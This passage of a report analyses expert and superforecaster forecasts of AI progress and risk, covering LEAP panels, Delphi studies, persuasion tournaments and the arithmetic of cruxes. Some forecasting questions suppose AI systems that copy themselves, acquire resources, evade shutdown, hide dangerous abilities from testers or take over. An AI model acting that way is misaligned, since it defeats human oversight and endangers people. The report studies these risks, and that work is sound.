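Statisticians call this the law of total variance. In this example, half of the variation is uncertainty and half is disagreement, nearly the same split that Murphy and colleagues found for the expert panel. Across all the questions on which panellists could give a range, uncertainty within individuals made up 49% of the variation and disagreement between them 51%.

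For this calculation, the researchers had to fit a full curve to each person's three figures, which meant guessing how likely that person thinks extreme outcomes are. The raw answers suggest a similar balance, at least for the question about work hours. The middle half of the experts gave central estimates between 9% and 30%, and the typical expert's own low and high estimates were 9% and 28%. So the spread between experts was about as wide as the typical expert's own range.

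Maya and Tom have different averages, but both think 20% is quite possible. A report that gives only their averages makes them look more opposed than they are.

Disagreement also grows the further ahead people look. In the forecasts of work hours, it accounted for about 35% of the variation for 2025 and 47% for 2030. The total variation grew too, and the spread of the experts' averages rose from about 3 to about 15 percentage points.

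But the percentages can mislead anyone who wants to measure convergence. Suppose Maya and Tom both read more and become more confident, without changing their averages. She now expects 22.5% or 27.5%, and he expects 12.5% or 17.5%. The variance within each of them falls from 25 to 6.25, while the variance between them stays at 25, so disagreement rises from 50% to 80% of the total. Measuring convergence therefore requires tracking the variance between people rather than its share of the total.

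The calculation also does not explain the disagreement, most of which is between people in the same line of work. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four professional groups, and few were statistically significant, even though one might expect economists to be more sceptical than people in the industry.

### Disagreeing about AI or about its effects

Two people can disagree about economic growth because they expect different AI systems, or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. To separate these causes, an organiser can describe a level of AI progress and ask everyone to forecast growth assuming that level is reached.

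Suppose Maya gives a 60% chance to rapid AI progress and Tom gives it 40%. Both expect the economy to grow by 2% a year without it. With it, Maya expects 5% and Tom 3%. Their overall forecasts are:

Maya: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 2% = 3.8%

Tom: 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 2% = 2.4%

Tom's and Maya's forecasts are 1.4 points apart. If Tom accepted Maya's view of how likely rapid progress is, his forecast would rise to 2.6% and the gap would shrink only to 1.2 points. If he instead accepted her view of its effect on growth, his forecast would rise to 3.2% and the gap would shrink to 0.6. They should therefore discuss economics, since another hour on the latest AI models would do little to narrow the gap.

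LEAP's later waves use questions of this kind. The slow scenario describes AI that is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the ninth wave, on dangers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* those of the tenth, on benefits, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. These are some of the median expert's forecasts:

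| Outcome | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

A catastrophe here means the death, within five years, of over a tenth of the people who were living when those five years began.

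The pace of AI progress makes a large difference to the forecasts on these questions, so disagreement about them could come partly from different expectations about AI. The pace hardly changes the forecasts for life satisfaction. The world average is about 5.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median forecasts for 2040 mostly stay between 5.5 and 5.6 however fast AI progresses.

Experts still disagree when they are asked to assume the same scenario. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 but sees a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. On deaths from disease, many panellists doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep death rates high. Others replied that AI could reduce that poverty. This is a disagreement about causes, and better forecasts of AI capabilities would not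 settle it. The published medians don't show how much of the total disagreement is of this kind. Working that out requires each panellist's answers under every scenario and the probability they give each scenario.

As with crux questions, people may picture the same scenario differently, for example by assuming weak regulation along with rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison only partially identifies the extra risk from rapid progress.

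### What changed in nine months

In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (a "technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists spread their probabilities over the levels. The institute asked again in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The public's averages are included here for comparison.

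| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages rose, but by less than one might expect after nine months of fast progress in AI. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one, and the other 74% changed theirs by one level or less.

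The gap between the averages of experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, which is some sign that experts also moved closer to each other.

Nobody can tell whether the panel caused this convergence, because no similar group of experts outside the panel was asked the same question. New AI models came out between the two waves, and everyone could see them. The panellists could also see LEAP's published results and may have moved towards the median without hearing any new arguments.

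### Delphi panels

Some panels deliberately show members the group's answers. In a Delphi study, the experts first answer on their own. The organisers then share a summary of the group's answers, usually the median and sometimes with reasons, and ask the same questions again. After a few rounds, they take the median or mean of the last answers as the group's judgement. Members stay anonymous to each other throughout, so that no one defers to a famous name or has to back down in public.

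Suppose five experts put the chance of some AI disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%. They learn that the median is 5%, and in the second round they answer 3%, 4%, 5%, 10% and 12%. The range has narrowed from 39 percentage points to 9, but the median is still 5%.

An expert who moves from 40% to 12% between rounds may have read a good argument from a colleague, or may have felt foolish for being so far from everyone else. The numbers are the same in both cases, but only the first involves any gain in understanding. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a particular person, though not the pressure to agree with the majority. Organisers can reduce that pressure by asking people with extreme estimates to explain them before the next round, and by asking anyone who changes their estimate to say why.

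A Delphi study that reports only its points of consensus leaves out the results that would be most useful to people who disagree. Researchers at MIT have applied the Delphi method to the risks of AI. The American Foundation for the Blind also ran a Delphi study on AI, and published tables of the statements on which its experts did not reach consensus. The next group of researchers can use lists like these to decide where to start.

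### A 23% chance of what?

Few people read a full panel report, so the headline figures matter. In LEAP's first results, one such figure was the 23% chance that the average expert gave to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Murphy and colleagues used it as evidence that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

The experts had not given that probability. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. A critic in an online forum pointed out that this is like forecasting a candidate's share of the vote. Forecasting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

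The difference can be large. Suppose Tom gives a 10% chance to progress that is plainly rapid, in which case he thinks 80% of the panel would choose "rapid". He expects 15% of the panel to choose it even if progress is slower, because people will judge the same events differently. The share he expects is:

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%

So Tom would answer about 22%, close to the panel's average, although he thinks rapid progress has only a 10% chance. His answer would match his own probability only if he expected the whole panel to agree in 2030 about what had happened.

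The same critic had earlier objected that the best-fitting scenario may still fit badly. If progress in 2030 falls somewhere between moderate and rapid, "rapid" could be the closest match even if most of its description had not come true. That description included AI that writes prize-worthy novels and invents cures for cancer. The institute accepted both points and changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but much harder to take in, and it is weaker evidence about what the experts themselves expect.

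A later headline has a similar problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100, with "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". But the survey asked two questions. The first was how likely it is that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. The second was when this would happen if it happened at all, and the median answer was 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% × 50% = 40%, and would reach even odds some time between 2050 and 2065.

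The definition of AGI also shifts. In the survey, an AGI had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post describes AGI as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. That is a higher bar, so a reader who relied on the footnote would think the experts more bullish than they are.

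The institute has also compared figures that measure different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a new project by contrasting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with LEAP's experts. It gives Amodei's estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and the experts' as a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The experts were forecasting the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, a much wider category than extinction, so if Amodei did mean extinction, the real gap is bigger than it looks. But the institute's link leads to a news report about his "p(doom)", a phrase people use for many different outcomes, so he may have meant something else.

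### Good Judgment's complaint

In the fifth wave, the institute asked respondents when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post on the results, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

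The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the post left out the most important part of the full report. Many of the superforecasters who expected an early AI win also thought that it would not mean much. Their reasons were that the test includes many questions on weather, sport and finance, where AI benefits from more data, and that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024 on different questions. The organisers also test several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them may eventually win by luck.

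Good Judgment, which supplied the superforecasters for LEAP, has a commercial interest here. It sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, which may stop buying them if AI can forecast equally well.

Its complaint is partly right. The post did mention the disagreement, calling the significance of the achievement "debated", but it gave none of the reasons. Without them, a reader would take an early date as a sign of confidence in AI, when for some superforecasters it was partly a criticism of the test. Good Judgment's own account is not entirely consistent either, because it also quotes a superforecaster who thought the last stretch would be "brutally hard" for AI, which is an argument for a later date and not for an early win that means little.

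A few months later the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the best AI models were approaching the accuracy of superforecasters. The dispute over what the test measures now matters more, because the two organisations could agree on the scores and still disagree about whether AI can replace human forecasters.

### What happens to the reasons

The experts and superforecasters in LEAP wrote over 600,000 words of rationales in the first three waves, and the public wrote about a million more. Murphy and colleagues encouraged detailed rationales by offering prizes for the best. People and language models judge the rationales together, and the judging criteria are secret so that panellists can't write to please the judges.

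These rationales can reveal disagreements that the numerical forecasts don't show. In the fourth wave, most forecasters expected AI companies to become more valuable and data centres to multiply, but the Forecasting Research Institute found deep disagreement about why in their written explanations. Some panellists thought that high valuations and rapid building were signs of a bubble. Others thought that AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring more people. Panellists with these opposing views could give the same forecast for 2030 and be counted as agreeing.

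Almost no one will read hundreds of thousands of words, so the institute summarises them. In its posts, it tends to write that "many" forecasters made one argument and "several" another. Readers cannot easily tell whether an argument came from half the panel or from five people, or whether the people who made it gave higher forecasts than the rest. The institute could help by reporting how many panellists gave each reason and the median forecast of those panellists.

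Summaries can also name a kind of reason without giving the reason itself. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* makes this criticism of Good Judgment's work. When the company published an analysis of the origins of Covid-19 by 50 superforecasters, it said they had used base rates, scientific evidence and the views of intelligence agencies, but didn't say what any of these were. An opponent can't answer an argument in that form or restate it in a paraphrase test.

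### Do panellists understand each other better?

None of these panels has reported measuring its effect on mutual understanding. The Chicago panel records economists' views, and LEAP records how far apart forecasts are and whether they change. Neither has tested whether its members can state each other's reasons more accurately after a year of taking part. There is no strong reason to expect a large effect, since LEAP's panellists answer alone and do not argue with each other, unlike participants in the institute's 2022 persuasion tournament. Separate experiments have studied whether the public learns from hearing what experts think.

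LEAP could start measuring this with little extra work, because it already asks panellists to predict each other's opinions. Besides the question about the three scenarios, Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of expert panellists would agree, in 2030, that particular weaknesses were serious limitations of the best AI systems. Panellists could get this wrong by misjudging either the technology or their colleagues. If the institute asked what panellists think now, errors would come only from misjudging colleagues, and it could check the guesses against the panel's own answers from the same month.

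## Persuasion tournaments and adversarial collaborations between experts and forecasters

Unlike LEAP's panellists, experts and superforecasters in two earlier Forecasting Research Institute projects argued with each other about AI for weeks or months. The institute compared their forecasts before and after. These projects provide the most direct evidence on whether informed people who disagree about AI risk can change each other's minds.

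### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

Most forecasting tournaments reward accuracy. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that this works poorly for extreme risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages of deliberation. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

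The second reward gives people no credit for persuading others of a mistake. But nobody can yet check whether a forecast about 2100 became more accurate, so this reward is hardest to apply to the questions that divided people most.

The AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

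Critics blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that two months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted he had forgotten that intelligent people still thought AI was mostly hype, so he arrived unprepared to argue with them. Damien Laird observed that the teams wrote fewer comments as the months went on.

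### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

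| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, with an average of 24.6% against the superforecasters' 9.7%. But the two groups were almost equally accurate over the full 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off on the price of green hydrogen, which was $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

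The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of any long-run risk. This is a weak test for AI, because many of the 38 questions concerned energy or weapons. The four AI results are some evidence that the more worried group had a better sense of how fast AI was advancing, but they are little help in judging whether fast progress leads to extinction, which was the main dispute.

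### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed its next project partly to answer the critics. The project ran in April and May 2023, covered only AI, and had 22 participants, compared with the tournament's 169. Rosenberg and colleagues chose eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasons well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, helped them find the eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists familiar with the subject.

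Most of the discussion took place on a private forum. Moderators started threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

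The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the medians therefore fell from 250 to about 170.

The concerned participants' final estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%, and the most worried sceptic finished at 2%. The least worried member of the concerned group was therefore much closer to that sceptic than to the group's most worried member.

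Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three did so because of the response of governments and the public. A fourth found the extinction of other human species a less bleak precedent than expected, and a fifth moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that leaves people alive.

Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about the dangers of a period in which AI is gaining control but is not yet clearly superior. Another participant had at first overlooked that a permanent collapse would count as well as extinction. So some people responded to arguments, but their estimates moved in both directions and by too little to change the medians much.

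Limited changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory had evolved a bit.

### Could each side state the other's case?

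Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides had not engaged enough or did not understand each other's arguments.

The researchers tested this mainly with a survey at the end of the project, which asked every participant for the three best arguments each side had made. They grouped the answers under headings and compared each side's account of its own arguments with its opponents' account of them. The table shows how well the concerned group summarised the sceptics' arguments.

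| Sceptics' own arguments | Among the concerned group's summaries? |
|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong by 2100 | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Theory without real examples deserves little weight | Yes |
| People will probably solve the problems of alignment and control | Roughly |
| There is too little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people | No |
| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | No |

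The sceptics' summaries matched five of the concerned group's six headings, omitting only the argument that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics also attributed an argument for precaution to the concerned group, which had not listed it among its own best arguments.

The researchers concluded that each side had a good model of the other. That is broadly fair, but the concerned group's summaries in the table omit two sceptical arguments that matter. One is about how soon AI will surpass people in every relevant way, and the other is about how likely it is to develop goals that give it a reason to kill everyone. The researchers later identify these same two themes as being behind the long-term disagreement. Some individuals did mention the arguments, including one who called the delay in bringing AI into the economy the sceptics' most helpful point.

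Some summaries might also have failed if an opponent had judged them. Several sceptics wrote of AI becoming "super-sentient", or described sentience as the source of the danger. But the concerned participants' arguments were about capability and goals, and a system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. Another sceptic wrote more vividly, in the voice of a concerned participant who complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

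This was therefore a fairly weak paraphrase test. The researchers judged the similarity themselves, knowing who had written what, and did not ask either side to accept or reject the other's summaries. They also pooled the answers of eleven people, so a match shows only that at least one person in the group could state an argument. Without a survey at the start, nobody can tell how much the participants learned from the project. The video calls came closer to a paraphrase test because the opponent could object, but the researchers' conclusion rests mainly on the survey.

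They call the evidence against the first explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, since the results make it unlikely that people's estimates differed by a factor of two hundred because they had never heard the other side's case, but don't show how deeply anyone understood it.

### How much would an answer tell you?

The second explanation was that the two sides expected different events by 2030. If so, the right short-term questions should account for much of their disagreement about 2100. Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the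 answer was "no".

They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to another one. A question about an event has little value of information for someone who thinks the event will almost certainly not happen, even if it would change their mind completely.

One of their examples is a person who puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of a yes. After a yes, the estimate would fall to 6.2%. After a no, it would rise to 29.7%. The two possible estimates average to the present one:

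0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The researchers measured the size of each change with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If 6.2% is the right estimate after a yes, the person can work out how much better they would score, on average, by using it instead of the old 25%. With logarithms to base 10, the gains are:

After a yes: 0.062 × log(0.062/0.25) + 0.938 × log(0.938/0.75) = 0.0536

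After a no: 0.297 × log(0.297/0.25) + 0.703 × log(0.703/0.75) = 0.0025

Value of information: 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so the crux is worth about 5% as much as the oracle. For half of the concerned participants, at least one question on the list was roughly this good or better. For half of the sceptics, at least one question was worth nearly 10% as much as the oracle or more, but an oracle is worth much less to someone who is already almost sure of the answer.

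The logarithmic scale counts a move from 0.1% to 0.2% as important, whereas the sceptics' changes would be barely visible in percentage points.

The table shows median answers to some of the questions. Before hearing any answer, the median sceptic's estimate was 0.1% and the median concerned participant's was 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
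|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tournament's superforecasters raise their median forecast of AI extinction to at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
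| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their estimates at all if those researchers became less worried. Participants probably meant that they would take a change of mind by people whose reasoning they trusted as a sign of good new evidence, not that they would simply copy their peers.

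The two groups' top five questions did not otherwise overlap. The concerned group wanted to know about alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including the one about economic growth, a common topic in debates about AI.

A sceptic's low starting estimate also limits how much they can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will later exceed 1%, because that possibility alone would raise their present estimate above 0.1%.

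### Questions that bring people closer

The answer to a question can inform two people without reducing their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated the "value of discrimination," which is how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. A negative value means the disagreement should grow.

By this measure the best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can do three things: devise effective ways to copy itself, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". For the pair with the median result, whom the researchers call Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned), the numbers were:

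| | Estimate now | Chance of a yes | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They are 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, and a no would narrow it to 19.2. To average these, the researchers need one probability of a yes for the pair, and they take the geometric mean of the odds. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315/0.685 = 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

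0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The published figure is 21.48 points. The researchers get it by measuring disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where it falls by 5.35%, and then subtracting 5.35% from the original 22.7 points. Measured directly in points, the gap shrinks by 1.0 instead of 1.2. By either measure, the best crux from eight weeks of work would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement in place.

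Even that small reduction occurs only because Blake and Yael assign different probabilities to a "yes". Yael's two possible estimates average to 22.9% when weighted by Yael's 31.5% probability of a "yes". Using the joint probability of 22.2% instead gives more weight to a reassuring "no", which lowers Yael's average by about a point and hardly changes Blake's. If the calculation used Yael's probability for both, the gap would not shrink.

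This is true of any crux. Let a and b be two people's present estimates, a₁ and b₁ their estimates after a yes, and a₀ and b₀ their estimates after a no. If both give a yes the same probability p, the expected gap is:

p(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p)(a₀ − b₀) = [p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀] − [p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₀] = a − b

When two people give the crux the same probability, the expected gap between their forecasts after they learn the answer is the same as the present gap, or larger if one answer would change which of them has the higher forecast. Disagreement on the researchers' logarithmic measure also cannot shrink in expectation under this condition.

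The question about a solution to the alignment problem is a good example, because the median in both groups was a 5% chance of a yes. Take a concerned person at 25% who would fall to 2% after a yes, and so must rise to about 26.2% after a no. A sceptic stays at 0.1% throughout. The gap is 24.9 points now, and would be 1.9 after a yes and 26.1 after a no:

0.05 × 1.9 + 0.95 × 26.1 = 24.9

A solution would nearly end the dispute, but waiting to see whether one appears is not expected to narrow it. Organisers who want convergence should therefore look for questions on which the two sides predict different answers, not just questions both sides consider important.

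The METR question, including a quicker version of it, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. It would narrow the disagreement mostly by making the concerned group less worried if the answer was no. In that case, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to about 23%. If the answer was yes, the median sceptic would raise theirs from 0.1% to 1%, but the sceptics thought a yes was very unlikely.

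Some members of the concerned group would even find a yes reassuring, because it would mean testers could spot dangerous abilities in time. Unlike the METR question, which was expected to reduce disagreement, the question about alignment researchers was expected to increase it by about a tenth for the median pair, because only the concerned participant cared about the answer and both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds.

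### Interviewing experts for better questions

These cruxes may have been weak because nobody had thought of the right questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find cruxes. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and that would substantially change this estimate. Some events were conditional on an earlier one, so the answers formed a branching tree.

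The researchers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters rated how informative each question was. The superforecasters also rated the ten AI questions with the most participants on two public forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than those from the websites (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times more informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

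The best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale followed by an ineffective response, was 6.34% as informative as an oracle. The second-best, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms by administrative means, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best question from the public websites, about progress on aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%.

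The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to find indicators of extinction. It also covers only 13 of the 75 new questions. Still, it shows that the AI questions that attract the most forecasters are poor guides to what would change a sceptical forecaster's mind about extinction.

The interviews also produced a larger share of questions about actual harms from AI, about 20% compared with 7% on the websites. Superforecasters tended to prefer these, while experts also valued questions about alignment and advanced capabilities, much as in the adversarial collaboration. But McCaslin and colleagues measured how much each person would learn, not whether two opponents would move closer, so a highly rated question is not necessarily a good crux for a pair.

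### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation for the disagreement was that the groups had different expectations for the more distant future, although both expected powerful AI to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI exceeding human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

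The two groups disagreed widely about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics' reasons were that people would still have to do a long tail of important tasks, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

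At one participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: human extinction, the loss of half the population, and median well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

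Each row is a separate median, so the columns may not add up to 100%. The last row corresponds to the 40% and 30% chances of a bad outcome over the whole period. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a two-study version of the work for the journal *Risk Analysis*, also describes agreement at 30% to 40% over these much longer horizons.

This agreement combines two changes to the question, a wider set of outcomes and a later deadline. Readers can use the table to separate them.

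| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Wider set of outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Wider set of outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

If the gap is measured as a ratio, most of the narrowing comes from including outcomes less extreme than extinction. If it is measured in percentage points, including those outcomes widens the gap, and only the longer horizon narrows it. The result is helpful because it shows that most of the sceptics did not think AI was safe. Several called their own forecasts worryingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity warrant the same response. But two people can both say 30% or 40% when one is thinking of extinction this century and the other of a surveillance state centuries from now, and they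 would probably still disagree about what governments should do this year.

### Different starting points

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about things more basic than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they differed on which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

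One concerned participant described the difference as a choice of which chain of probabilities to multiply. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with a 50% chance, survival has about a 3% chance and the risk is about 97%. Someone's answer can depend almost entirely on whether they treat survival or extinction as the default.

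Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics preferred historical comparisons. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One said the concerned group might reason this way only about AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects it to continue. The researchers have not settled the question and propose checking whether the difference also appears in debates on other topics.

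### Should they have agreed?

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann suggests that the two groups should have moved much closer together. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states it, rational people who start from the same probabilities cannot keep disagreeing once their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows these things, knows that the others know them, and so on.

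Suppose Maya and Tom both start with a 10% probability that an AI system is dangerous. Each runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Maya's test comes back positive, so she moves to 31%. Tom's comes back negative, so he moves to 3%. When they share their numbers, each can work out the other's test result. The two results cancel out, so both return to 10% without having discussed the evidence.

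Now suppose that Tom starts at 0.1% instead. After they exchange results, Maya is back at 10% and Tom at 0.1%, and neither has made a mistake. The theorem requires a common starting point, which the sceptics and the concerned group did not have. It also requires each side to consider the other rational. Most of the sceptics would have ignored a change of mind by leading alignment researchers, so they evidently did not trust those researchers' reasoning in this way. One sceptic behaved a little as the theorem suggests, doubling a very low estimate after noticing that most people's estimates were higher.

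Double crux gives a more practical reason to expect people to change their views. The technique is taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. Each person looks for a belief they hold that, if it turned out to be false, would change their mind about the main dispute. The two then look for a question that plays this role for both of them and that they answer differently, and they investigate it instead of the original dispute. If they can settle it, at least one of them should change their view.

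For example, Maya and Tom might find that both would change their minds depending on whether AI systems can hide dangerous abilities from testers. Maya thinks they can and Tom thinks they can't, so they could examine the test results together.

The collaboration's calls followed much the same plan, but the participants struggled to find a shared crux. The questions that mattered most to one group mattered little to the other, and no single question accounted for much of either side's view. The best candidate questions won't have answers until 2030, so the participants could not settle them by talking. If the real crux is how far to trust a long theoretical argument, no test of an AI system will settle it quickly.

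### Who took part and what they were asked

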